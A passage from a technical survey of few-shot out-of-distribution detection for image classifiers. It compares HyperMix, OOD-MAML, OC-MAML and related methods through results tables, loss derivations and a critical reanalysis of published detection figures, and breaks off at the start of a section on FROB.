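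Mehta and colleagues drew the mixing weights from a beta distribution and chose its two parameters on the validation classes. For OOE-Mix, the distributions for both datasets are centred on 0.5, so a weight of 0.7 is high and a typical label gives 0.6 to the true class and 0.1 to each of the others. The published equations add only blends to the queries. If the code follows them, the network almost never trains on an unmixed outlier and has to extrapolate to outliers from pictures that are about half known.

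The distribution chosen for ParamMix on MiniImageNet is stranger. Its mean is about 0.01, so the average blend is 99% one image and 1% the other. More than nine in ten blends contain less than 5% of the second image, so ParamMix mostly adds near-copies of the support images.

### What the outliers add and what the blending adds

The tests follow the protocol of the running example on both CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet. The methods below share one encoder design and one hypernetwork design. Outlier exposure and OEC, the out-of-episode classifier, use the same unused classes as OOE-Mix, without blending. The AUROCs for 5-way tasks were:

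| Method | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 10-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot | MiniImageNet, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 0.784 | 0.814 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| OEC | 0.791 | 0.821 | 0.728 | 0.750 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| ParamMix | 0.792 | 0.822 | 0.739 | 0.755 |
| OOE-Mix | 0.811 | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| HyperMix | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.750 | 0.775 |

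On CIFAR-FS, most of the improvement comes from using outliers rather than from blending them. Unblended outliers raise the AUROC by 0.033 with five shots and 0.017 with ten, and HyperMix adds only another 0.007 and 0.001. On MiniImageNet, blending contributes more. Unblended outliers raise the AUROC by 0.011 with five shots and lower it by 0.004 with ten, while HyperMix adds a further 0.012 and 0.027. Averaged over the four settings, blending contributes slightly less than the outliers do, but its effect is uneven. OOE-Mix alone does worse than plain outlier exposure in one setting and better than the full HyperMix in another.

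The margins of error are mostly around 0.004, so some of these differences are too small to interpret. ParamMix raised the 5-shot AUROC on MiniImageNet by 0.012 while hardly blending anything, which suggests that even a difference of that size can come from something other than the blending, such as chance variation between training runs.

The few-shot classifier matters as much as the outliers. Replacing a prototypical network with the plain hypernetwork raised the 5-shot AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-FS from 0.754 to 0.784. The outliers that helped the hypernetwork made the prototypical network worse, and its AUROC fell to 0.731 with outlier exposure and 0.743 with OEC. This may be because a prototypical network can make an outlier's output uniform only by moving the embeddings, which may disturb the known classes, whereas the hypernetwork can also adjust the weights.

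Blending also helped classification. On CIFAR-FS, HyperMix correctly classified 81.3% of the known 5-shot queries, compared with 78.9% for the plain hypernetwork. On MiniImageNet, the figures were 74.4% and 72.1%. This agrees with the finding in *POODLE* that images from outside a task can help a classifier within it.

The detector is still weak in absolute terms. Its FPR@90 on 5-shot CIFAR-FS is 0.537, so a threshold that accepts nine of the ten known queries also accepts more than five of the ten unknown ones. Neither accuracy nor AUROC alone measures how often a user gets a right answer. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), which deals with video, adds a joint measure that credits a known query only if the system both accepts it and classifies it correctly. HyperMix's published figures imply that it would do this for between 71% and 81% of known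 queries at the threshold above. About half of the roughly 14 images accepted in an average episode would then have a correct label.

Newer few-shot open-set results are hard to compare with those in this table because the protocols differ. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also builds unknown classes from known ones, but works with features instead of pixels. It estimates the feature distribution of each known class and combines these distributions into artificial unseen classes. Generating features takes less computation than generating images and avoids the unnatural overlaid images that Mixup produces.

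### Too few images for a covariance matrix

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.637 on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, compared with 0.784 for MSP, although it beats MSP by a wide margin when data are plentiful. PEELER learns the weight matrix for this distance, whereas this detector uses the inverse of a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the known images vary in each direction, so directions with more variation count for less. The detector must estimate $\Sigma$ from the 25 support images, which provide only 20 independent deviations once the five class averages are subtracted. The estimate therefore contains variation in at most 20 of the 640 directions and has no inverse.

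Software can get around this by ignoring the empty directions or by adding a small number to every variance, but neither works well. If a query differs from its class average by 1 in a direction with a variance of 4, that adds 0.25 to the squared distance. If the software assumes a variance of 0.001 in an empty direction, a difference of 0.1 there adds 10. Any new image will differ from the support images in many of those directions, whether or not its class is known, so the score mostly reflects variation that the support set was too small to measure. Ten shots raise the number of usable directions to 45 and the AUROC to 0.675. Mehta and colleagues confirm the diagnosis by comparing the matrix's singular values in few-shot and many-shot settings. pNML, another method that needs an inverse computed from the support features, did worse still, at 0.604.

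Some of the deficit may come from how Mehta and colleagues adapted the method. The original uses learned weights to combine scores from several encoder layers. Those weights overfitted, so their version takes the largest layer score instead, although log-densities from layers of different sizes are not on a common scale.

The obvious fix is to move the estimated covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* on ImageNet features, where data were abundant, and detection improved steadily as the matrix got closer to the identity. With the identity matrix, the Mahalanobis score becomes the Euclidean distance to the nearest class average, which is the minimum-distance score of Wang's group. HyperMix's comparison leaves this score out, which is a serious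 omission because minimum distance needs no covariance matrix and avoids the flaw of the softmax.

### A doubt about the out-of-episode classifier

In the table, OEC's binary loss scores 0.791 on 5-shot CIFAR-FS and a uniform label scores 0.817, so the binary loss seems to make poorer use of the outliers. The comparison may be unfair, however, because the formula printed in the supplement to the HyperMix paper defines OEC's score as the logarithm of the MSP, and the sigmoid of that logarithm, as noted earlier, never exceeds 0.5.

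An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the limit does no harm in testing, but it could in training. If the MSP is $p$, the loss pushes the log-probability of a known query up with strength $1/(1+p)$ and that of an outlier down with strength $p/(1+p)$. The strength is always at least 0.5 for a known query and at most 0.5 for an outlier. At $p = 0.9$ the values are 0.53 and 0.47, so a known query that the network already recognises is pushed harder than an outlier that it confidently mistakes for a known class.

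*AP-OOD* (2026), an OOD detector for text, has the same problem because its score is a negative squared distance, which can't exceed zero. It replaces the sigmoid with an exponential, so the probability that an input is ID can take any value from 0 to 1. The same change in OEC would turn the probability back into the MSP and raise the push on the outlier in the example from 0.47 to 9.

The printed formula may therefore handicap OEC, but the code may include an offset or a scale that the formula omits. Checking the implementation would settle this. Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of training should perform similarly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) compared them on ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A binary discriminator that shared its network with the classifier detected outliers about as well as outlier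 exposure did.

### Wrong images in the support set

Users sometimes mislabel images, so Mehta and colleagues also tested support sets containing mislabeled images. They replaced between 10% and 40% of the support images with images of unknown classes and kept the original labels. To make the test harder, they drew all the replacements for each known class from a single unknown class. A set of lion photographs might then include several wolves, and the weights for "lion" would partly fit wolves.

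The paper doesn't state the number of shots in its noise test, but the figures fit 10-shot tasks. (For the entropy score on MiniImageNet, the main table gives the same 10-shot result as for CIFAR-FS, 0.719. This is probably a copying error, since the noise test gives 0.630 with only 10% noise.) HyperMix had the highest AUROC at every noise level on both datasets, though every method declined as noise increased. On CIFAR-FS, HyperMix fell from 0.832 with a clean support set to 0.819 with 10% noise and 0.664 with 40%, where MSP on the plain hypernetwork scored 0.639. HyperMix therefore keeps its small lead but gives little protection against the noise.

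The support set is the only definition of the known classes, so no detector could do much better without some way of finding the intruders. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, reports a more extreme case of the same mechanism. A benchmark of scanned documents treated memos as unknown, although memos had stayed in the data that defined the known classes. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, because it correctly scored the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

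### Blends as test outliers

Another experiment on CIFAR-FS used blended images as the outliers. On blends of a known and an unknown class, HyperMix had an AUROC of 0.834, about the same as for ordinary outliers. This result is less impressive because OOE-Mix trains on exactly this kind of image. On blends of two known classes, the AUROC was only 0.620 and the FPR@90 was 0.864.

Mehta and colleagues explain that ParamMix smooths the boundaries between known classes, while OOE-Mix regulates what happens outside them, and they suggest that HyperMix tends to combine both strengths. The results only partly support this. On blends of two known classes, ParamMix alone reached 0.659 and OOE-Mix alone 0.610, so HyperMix keeps little of ParamMix's advantage.

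It is debatable whether a detector should reject such a blend. The closest natural equivalent is a photograph that contains both a crab and a guitar, and many users would rather get either label than a rejection. A low score on this test is a weakness only for users who want the detector to reject any input that doesn't match exactly one class.

### Does the classifier answer the right question?

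Li and colleagues, whose paper extends one published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, object to detecting outliers with a supervised classifier. Such a classifier learns whatever features separate its own classes. One trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently give an aeroplane one of those labels, because nothing in its training required features that set aeroplanes apart. Outlier detection requires a measure of whether any label fits, but MSP measures uncertainty about which one does.

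In their experiments, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. ImageNet photographs that fit several labels got low confidence, even though they came from the training distribution. The AUROC for separating these photographs from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

In their view, outlier exposure does not remove the problem, because the classifier still has only the known classes to choose from. They grant that it improved detection on most of their tests with new classes. But it didn't help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers, and it lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than ten percentage points. That loss is a concern for anyone who wants to use HyperMix on images of varying quality. HyperMix's accuracy rose in the published tests, but those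 tests did not include altered images.

The best reply is in the older paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues. They derive what a classifier trained with outlier exposure would output if it minimised its expected loss perfectly. Let $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ be the probability that $x$ is a known example and not one of the training outliers. The ideal output for class $k$ is

$$p^*(k\mid x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{N}$$

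If an image has a 70% chance of being known, and its class is certain if it is, the formula for five classes gives 0.76 for that class and 0.06 for each of the other four, the same numbers as in the OOE-Mix label above. OOE-Mix in effect treats the known share of the pixels as the probability that the image is known. The formula includes this probability, which Li and colleagues find missing, so after outlier exposure the classifier's output does reflect where an input came from.

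However, MSP also depends on how clearly the query belongs to one particular class, which can make it misleading about whether the query is known. A query that is 90% likely to be known but could equally well belong to either of two classes has an ideal MSP of $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1/5 = 0.47$. A query that is only 40% likely to be known, with no doubt about the class, gets $0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52$. MSP therefore ranks the probable outlier as more familiar, and more training would not correct this, because both values are already ideal. An extra output for "none of these", which HyperMix lacks, would correct it. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal value of this output is exactly the probability of being an outlier. The video benchmark mentioned earlier includes a version for few-shot tasks, with a "garbage" prototype that competes with the known classes.

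The reply also depends on the training outliers representing the later ones, since the probability in the formula is defined relative to them. Li and colleagues illustrate what happens when the training outliers are unrepresentative. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra "unknown" class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

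Few-shot meta-training is less exposed to this than that network was, because its encoder has learned to distinguish 64 classes instead of two and its outliers change with every episode. If hamsters were among the base classes, they would sometimes be the outliers in an episode that includes porcupines. Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes, though they found that even very large pretrained models still made some of the errors.

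They also found that the most useful features for detection depend on which outliers a system will encounter. Selecting the right features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis scoring by more than ten points on average, but this required examples of the outliers, and features selected for one outlier set worked worse on others. Similarly, Balachandran reports that a linear classifier with access to labelled outliers reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 in 19 test settings, and no detector fitted only to known data came close to matching it. So outliers can supply information that the known images don't, if they are the right kind. HyperMix's benchmarks easily meet that condition, and Mehta and colleagues did not test the method on outliers from a different dataset.

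## Learning to synthesise unknown-class examples: OOD-MAML

The methods described so far take their outliers from photographs of unused base classes, either whole or blended. OOD-MAML also trains on artificial images. It learns their pixel values, then alters them for each new task. *OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) builds on MAML, which learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task.

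Jeong and Kim train the network on one class at a time. A support set might contain five photographs of lions, all labelled 1, from which the network must learn to separate lions from everything else. Because the set has no examples of anything else, the network can reduce its loss by calling every image a lion. They conclude that, without outliers, MAML would produce "trivial classifiers" that accept any input, so they add a few fake images labelled 0.

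The idea came from few-shot classification. In *MetaGAN*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2018) attached a generator to a few-shot classifier and trained the classifier to tell real images from generated ones, which they argue sharpens its decision boundary. OOD-MAML drops the generator because GANs are hard to train, and instead stores three or five fake images that training adjusts directly. Each fake for MiniImageNet consists of 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers, far fewer than the weights of a generator. We don't know whether these simpler fakes work as well, since a referee in NeurIPS's published reviews of *OOD-MAML* (2020) noted that Jeong and Kim had not compared the two methods experimentally.

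### From five lions to a lion detector

Let $x_1,\dots,x_K$ be the support images of one task, $u_1,\dots,u_M$ the fakes, and $f_\theta(x)$ the network's probability that $x$ belongs to the known class. The adaptation loss is cross-entropy on both groups:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; u) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_\theta(x_k) \; - \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-f_\theta(u_m)\big)$$

For task $i$, the network starts with a gradient step on this loss, using the fakes as they are:

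$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; u)$$

The result is a provisional detector. It is usually too permissive, because the same fakes serve every task and may look nothing like a lion. OOD-MAML therefore moves the fakes:

$$u_i = u + \beta \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_u\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_i; u)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_u$ gives the direction in which changing the fakes' pixels would increase the provisional detector's loss. Each fake therefore moves towards images the detector wrongly accepts. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, and $\beta$, which is positive and also learned, sets how far each pixel moves ($\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel). Jeong and Kim use the sign because the gradient can be so small that an ordinary step would hardly change the fakes.

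The network then trains on the old and new fakes together:

$$\theta_i^{\text{adapt}} = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_i; u, u_i)$$

As printed, this update starts again from $\theta$ but uses the gradient at $\theta_i$. In the experiments, meta-testing takes three steps of the first update and five of each of the other two.

The outer loop evaluates the adapted detector on real queries from both the known class and other classes. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy that trains the out-of-episode classifier, with $f_{\theta_i^{\text{adapt}}}(x)$ as the probability that a query is ID. The outer loop sums this loss over several tasks and takes a gradient step on the starting weights $\theta$, the initial fakes $u$ and the step sizes $\beta$, which all tasks share. Although the fakes move to make the detector fail within each task, the outer loop trains their starting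 points so that the detector does better on real images.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy detector with one adjustable weight shows why the fakes have to move. Suppose images are points in a plane and the two support images of lions lie at (1, 2) and (3, 2), so their centre is (2, 2). The detector gives a point at distance $d$ from the centre a probability of $\sigma(r-d^2)$ of being a lion, so a larger weight $r$ makes it accept points farther from the centre. The weight starts at 2, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 2. The only fake starts at (−1, −1) and has a step size $\beta$ of 2 in each coordinate.

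1. Both lions have $d^2 = 1$ and a probability of 0.73, which is 0.27 short of the target. The fake has $d^2 = 18$ and a probability of almost zero, so it has no influence. The update raises $r$ to $2 + 2\times0.27 = 2.54$. The detector now accepts an unknown image at (2, 3.5), where $d^2 = 2.25$, with a probability of 0.57.
2. The loss on the fake would increase if the fake moved towards the lions. The gradient is only about 0.000001 in each coordinate, so an ordinary step would leave the fake where it is. The signed step moves it by 2 in each coordinate, to (1, 1). There $d^2 = 2$, and the detector mistakes the fake for a lion with a probability of 0.63.
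3. At $r = 2.54$, the lions fall short of their target by 0.18, while the two versions of the fake have an average probability of 0.32. The final weight is $2 + 2\times(0.18-0.32) = 1.72$. The lions now get 0.67, the moved fake 0.43 and the unknown image 0.37, so the detector accepts the lions and rejects the other two.

The step size matters as much as the direction. With $\beta = 3$, the fake would land on the centre of the lions with the label "unknown", and the update would push the classifier towards rejecting lions. The outer loop discourages such steps because its queries include more lions.

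### Five detectors in place of one classifier

At meta-testing, OOD-MAML splits the user's five classes into five one-class tasks and adapts a separate detector to each. If all five probabilities for a query are below a threshold $\lambda$, the system rejects the query as OOD. Otherwise it picks the class with the highest probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it labels a query as a vase if the probabilities are 0.12 for lion, 0.81 for vase, 0.30 for school bus, 0.05 for crab and 0.64 for guitar, and it rejects a query whose highest probability is 0.41. Since each probability comes from its own detector, they don't have to add up to one, and all of them can be low for an unfamiliar image. Prototypical networks and HyperMix don't allow this because they use a softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to one.

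The same network can handle any number of classes without further meta-training. On MiniImageNet it classified 63.2% of known queries correctly with three classes, 60.4% with five and 58.2% with seven. Jeong and Kim take this as evidence of robustness. The decline is oddly small. Guessing would be right 33% of the time with three classes and 14% with seven, so one would expect three-way tasks to be much easier. Ordinary MAML, trained for five classes, reached 59.3%.

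Splitting the task has two drawbacks. The lion detector never trains on the 20 support images of vases, buses, crabs and guitars, although these are real photographs of things that are not lions. False acceptances also accumulate, because an outlier is accepted if any one of the five detectors accepts it. If each detector wrongly accepted 10% of outliers and their errors were independent, the five together would accept 41%.

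### Results on 1,000 tasks

Jeong and Kim tested 5-way 5-shot tasks on Omniglot, CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet, with 25 known and 25 unknown queries per task. They compared OOD-MAML with ODIN and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, both designed for plentiful data. ODIN rescales the classifier's logits and slightly perturbs each image before computing the MSP. The true negative rate (TNR) in the table is the share of unknown queries that a method rejects. Detection accuracy is the share of all 50 queries that it correctly accepts or rejects. The score-based methods use thresholds that nominally accept 95% of known queries, and the figures are averages over 1,000 tasks.

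| Method | Omniglot, accuracy | Omniglot, TNR | CIFAR-FS, accuracy | CIFAR-FS, TNR | MiniImageNet, accuracy | MiniImageNet, TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN on MAML | 0.874 | 0.694 | 0.581 | 0.231 | 0.512 | 0.121 |
| ODIN on prototypical networks | 0.898 | 0.712 | 0.593 | 0.159 | 0.549 | 0.183 |
| Mahalanobis on MAML | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.560 | 0.300 | 0.511 | 0.143 |
| (N+1)-MAML | 0.914 | 0.872 | 0.504 | 0.105 | 0.502 | 0.075 |
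| (N+1)-MAML with fakes | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.202 | 0.542 | 0.101 |
| OOD-MAML, three fakes | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.675 | 0.549 | 0.621 | 0.677 |

OOD-MAML has the best figure in every column, and the two (N+1)-MAML rows help to explain why. Both versions use a single classifier with a sixth output for "unknown" and no separate threshold. Adding fakes raises detection accuracy by four or five points on each dataset. Replacing the single classifier with one detector per class adds another two points on Omniglot, 12 on CIFAR-FS and eight on MiniImageNet, so most of the gain on the two photographic datasets comes from the split into one-class tasks. The number of fakes seems to matter little, as five did about as well as three.

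The version without fakes is close to the trivial classifier that Jeong and Kim warn about. On MiniImageNet it rejects 7.5% of unknown queries and 7.1% of known ones (the latter inferred from its two figures).

### A threshold that did not transfer

The large differences in TNR are misleading, because the methods did not accept the same share of known queries. To set OOD-MAML's threshold, Jeong and Kim adapted it to 1,000 one-class tasks from the meta-training data and found the value that accepted 95% of known queries. They then used this threshold on five-way tasks made from novel classes. How many known queries it accepted there follows from the published averages. With equal numbers of known and unknown queries, detection accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate (TPR), the share of known queries accepted, and the TNR. Therefore

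$$\text{TPR} = 2\times\text{accuracy} - \text{TNR}$$

For OOD-MAML with three fakes, this arithmetic gives:

| Dataset | TPR at the nominal 95% setting | TPR at the nominal 98% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-FS | 80.1% | 88.6% |
| MiniImageNet | 56.4% | 73.5% |

Jeong and Kim do not report these rates. On MiniImageNet at the 95% setting, OOD-MAML's detector rejected 68% of unknown queries but also 44% of known ones. ODIN on MAML accepted about 90% of known queries there, so the TNRs of 0.677 for OOD-MAML and 0.121 for ODIN were measured at very different operating points.

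The drop in accepted known queries must come from lower scores on novel classes, since the five-way test gives each query five chances of acceptance and should accept more of them than the one-class tasks did. Omniglot has 1,200 characters for meta-training, and the threshold works well on new characters. The photographic datasets have only 64 base classes, which the network may partly memorise and therefore score higher than new ones.

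The comparison can be roughly corrected for the difference in thresholds by assuming that the scores of known and unknown queries follow normal distributions with the same spread. OOD-MAML's two rates on MiniImageNet then imply that it would reject about 25% of unknown queries if it accepted 90% of known ones, as ODIN on MAML did. That is still twice ODIN's 12%, but far below 68%. The same assumption gives OOD-MAML an AUROC of about 0.67 from either the 95% or the 98% setting. An AUROC from Jeong and Kim would have made the threshold irrelevant to the comparison, but they do not report one.

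At the nominal 98% setting, however, the correction puts ODIN on MAML ahead of OOD-MAML. ODIN on MAML accepted 96% of known queries and rejected 17% of unknown ones, while OOD-MAML rejected an estimated 12%. But the published figures for ODIN and Mahalanobis are hard to trust. At the 95% setting, the formula gives impossible TPRs above 100% for all three of these baselines on Omniglot and for ODIN on prototypical networks on CIFAR-FS. Their TNR also rises in seven of nine comparisons when the setting changes from 95% to 98%, although a looser threshold on the same scores cannot reject more outliers.

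According to the reviews, the submitted version compared OOD-MAML at a fixed threshold of 0.5 with baselines at a 95% true-positive rate (TPR). A NeurIPS referee objected and recommended the 95% rule for every method. The published version follows this advice, but the TPRs still don't match because the threshold comes from other classes.

Jeong and Kim's way of setting the threshold is at least realistic, because it needs no outliers from the new task. Most few-shot papers avoid the problem by choosing the threshold with hindsight or reporting only AUROC. But the result is discouraging, as a threshold intended to reject one in 20 known photographs rejected nearly nine in 20. The high rejection rate also limits the value of the classification results. The 60.4% accuracy on MiniImageNet must ignore rejections, since the system accepted only 56.4% of known queries and can't have labelled more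 than that correctly.

### What moving the fakes does

Jeong and Kim illustrate the adapted fakes with a CIFAR-FS task in which sunflowers are the known class and motorcycles are the outliers. They project the features from the network's last layer before the softmax onto two dimensions. If the network adapts only to the initial fakes, these lie far from the sunflowers, and the boundary between them is so loose that some motorcycles fall on the sunflower side. The network gives one motorcycle a probability of 0.987 of being a sunflower. After the fakes move, their features lie close to the sunflowers, the boundary tightens, and the same motorcycle gets 0.267. When motorcycles are the known class instead, the fakes move close to the motorcycle features, so the signed step produces different outliers for different tasks.

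A NeurIPS referee called this experiment "a bit anecdotal", which is a fair criticism because it used only one pair of classes, but a broader ablation supports its result. On 1,000 one-class tasks from CIFAR-FS, OOD-MAML had a detection accuracy of 0.792. With random starting images, which the signed step then moved as usual, accuracy fell to 0.742. With random noise in place of the moved fakes, it fell to 0.640. The ranking was the same on MiniImageNet, with accuracies of 0.701, 0.674 and 0.612. The size of the effect is less certain, because all three versions used weights that meta-training had tuned for the learned fakes. A fair test would repeat the meta-training for each version.

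A fake can have sunflower-like features and look nothing like a sunflower, because the signed step is the same operation as a well-known method of making adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool a classifier. The NeurIPS meta-review encouraged Jeong and Kim to show some of the fakes, but the published plots show only features. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that noisy images made useless outliers because their classifier learned to recognise the noise. OOD-MAML has some protection against this shortcut, since the outer loop penalises a detector that rejects fakes but accepts real images of other classes.

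### Real outliers in the outer loop

That protection depends on real outliers. Each meta-training task has 50 queries, 25 from the known class and 25 out-of-episode examples from other base classes. OOD-MAML needs these outliers for meta-training, just as the out-of-episode classifier does, but not for its adaptation step. Jeong and Kim acknowledge this in their closing statement, which describes a supervised approach evaluated in meta-training "not only with in-distribution samples, but also with OOD samples".

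This makes the comparison with ODIN and Mahalanobis less informative. Those detectors ran on classifiers meta-trained only on known-class queries, whereas OOD-MAML was meta-trained with 25 real outliers in every task. Its advantage could come from the fake examples, the real outliers or the separate detectors. (N+1)-MAML used the same meta-training data, so it is the better comparison, but its classifier has a different structure. There is no published result for one-class OOD-MAML meta-trained without the fake examples.

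### A detector that adapts without fakes

The closest substitute for that experiment comes from anomaly detection. In *Few-Shot One-Class Classification via Meta-Learning*, Frikha, Krompaß and colleagues (2020) also modified MAML to learn from a support set with a single class. Their method, OC-MAML, uses no synthesised examples. The inner loop trains only on normal images, and the outer loop evaluates the adapted network on equal numbers of normal and anomalous images.

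The resulting detector still rejects some images, although Jeong and Kim's reasoning implies that it should accept everything, because the inner loop takes only a few steps and the outer loop sets their starting point. In the two-dimensional example, a single step without any fakes raised $r$ from 2 to 2.54, and the detector then accepted the unknown image. If the outer loop had instead learned a starting value of 1.2, the same step would raise $r$ to 2.10. The detector would then give the lions a probability of 0.75 and the unknown image 0.46, so it would accept only the lions. Enough further steps would still lead to a detector that accepts far too much, but MAML does not take them.

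Frikha and colleagues explain the effect more generally with an approximation of MAML's outer gradient. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the loss on the support set, $g_2$ the gradient on the queries, both at the starting weights $\theta$, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the matrices of second derivatives. With one inner step of size $\alpha$,

$$g_{\text{MAML}} \approx g_2 - \alpha\,(H_2g_1 + H_1g_2) = g_2 - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

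The outer update subtracts this gradient, which moves the starting weights in a direction that increases $g_1\cdot g_2$. The two gradients then point in more similar directions, so a step that improves the loss on lions alone also improves the separation of lions from everything else. On MiniImageNet, the average cosine similarity between the gradients on normal images and on a balanced set was 0.28 after ordinary MAML and 0.42 after OC-MAML.

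By the same explanation, first-order versions of MAML should do poorly when the support set has only one class. These versions omit the term $H_1g_2$ to save computation. When the support and query sets contain the same mix of classes, the omitted and remaining terms are equal on average, so the remaining one still provides half of their combined effect. They are no longer equal when the support set has only one class. In tests with two support images on MiniImageNet, the first-order version classified 55.7% of queries correctly, compared with 69.1% for the full version and 50% by chance.

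The results allow a rough comparison with OOD-MAML's accuracy on one-class tasks, the figures from the ablation above. All of the percentages below refer to equal numbers of known and unknown queries:

| Dataset | OC-MAML, two images | OOD-MAML, five images | OC-MAML, ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 96.6% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-FS | 70.0% | 79.2% | 79.1% |
| MiniImageNet | 69.1% | 70.1% | 76.2% |

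OOD-MAML scores higher on CIFAR-FS than OC-MAML would be expected to with five images, and probably lower on MiniImageNet. The networks and training settings differ, so these comparisons can't show whether synthesised examples help. The table does show that they aren't necessary, because OC-MAML works without them and still scores above the 50% that a detector accepting everything would get.

Prototypical networks can also avoid synthesised examples. A one-class variant treats the origin of the embedding space as the prototype of everything unknown, and accepts a query if it lies closer to the known class's prototype than to the origin. Frikha and colleagues' implementation scored within four points of OC-MAML on three photographic benchmarks, and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-FS with two images. The variant takes no gradient steps on the user's images.

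Batch normalisation complicates all such results. This common network layer rescales features by their average and spread over a batch of images. If the queries pass through it together, the prediction for one depends on the others, and a fixed half-and-half mix of known and unknown queries can leak information. Frikha and colleagues computed the average and spread from the support images alone. OOD-MAML's network also uses batch normalisation, so a replication should check how it computes these statistics.

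They also tried OC-MAML on sensor readings from a milling machine. Labelled anomalies were rare, and experts had to cause them deliberately, for instance by slightly miscalibrating the process. Reserving those few anomalies for the outer loop made meta-training feasible, since ordinary MAML would have needed some in every support set. Given ten normal readings of a new operation, the detector achieved F1 scores, which reflect both missed anomalies and false alarms, between 80% and 96%. The method still required anomalies collected beforehand from related operations.

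### Outliers for classes that change in appearance

*Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also removes real outliers from the outer loop, but it solves a different problem, in which the known classes stay fixed while their appearance drifts, as when a driving system moves from clear weather into fog. The developer has plenty of labelled images from the original conditions and, during deployment, 100 unlabelled images from each new condition. Meta-training simulates the drift with unlabelled images from other conditions.

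The method makes its outliers from features instead of pixels. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each known class, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and samples 1,000 features from each distribution. It labels the least likely samples as unknown, assuming they lie near the edge of the class. The network then learns to separate these virtual outliers from known features with a binary loss on the energy score, $\log\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. At deployment, the method updates only a small adapter and the classifier.

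This procedure needs more data than a few-shot support set can provide, because it estimates the distributions from 500 stored features per class. With 100 per class, the average AUROC on rotated handwritten digits fell from 0.977 to 0.934. Performance would be far worse with five images per class, for the same reason that Mahalanobis detectors failed in the HyperMix tests.

*ARES* (2025), a later synthesis method, objects more broadly to outliers of this kind, arguing that imitating them from the known data limits their quality. It generates outliers by escaping from the known region instead of staying near its edge. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that virtual outliers were useful. They trained on upright digits and rotations of up to 60 degrees, then tested on rotations between 120 and 174 degrees. Adding the outlier loss raised the network's AUROC against rotated letters from 0.941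 to 0.965 and reduced the share of letters it accepted at a 95% TPR from 35% to 14%.

Classification was much weaker than detection in this test. The full method labelled only 35.6% of the rotated digits correctly, though this was the best result among the methods compared. When Wu and colleagues introduced the outlier loss a third of the way through training instead of two thirds, the AUROC against letters rose to 0.997, but classification accuracy on the digits fell to 28.7%. On CIFAR-10 images with gradually changing frost, fog and other corruptions, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.706 and an accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 0.664 and 59.1% for the next best method.

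## Generating outliers at the class boundary: FROB

Wu and colleagues took their virtual outliers from the low-density edge of a fitted distribution. *FROB* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) trains a generator to produce whole images near that edge. It describes this approach as self-supervised negative data augmentation, negative because the generated images represent the unknown and self-supervised because nobody has to label them.

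Unlike in the running example, the few shots in FROB are outliers, between 80 and 1,830 in most tests. The known data are plentiful, with 50,000 training images for CIFAR-10 or 73,257 for SVHN. FROB does not use episodic meta-learning and has no novel classes. Its generator is trained for one fixed set of ten classes, whereas Jeong and Kim learn fake images across tasks so that they can adapt to a new one. A user with 25 photographs of new classes would have to retrain everything on far too little data. FROB is still relevant to the few-shot problem because it tests whether a generator can replace outliers that nobody has collected.

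### A classifier and a generator

FROB's classifier minimises a loss with two terms. Let $x_i$ be the known images, $x'_m$ the outliers and $p(k\mid x)$ the probability of class $k$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)\; -\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\Big(1-\max_k p(k\mid x'_m)\Big)$$

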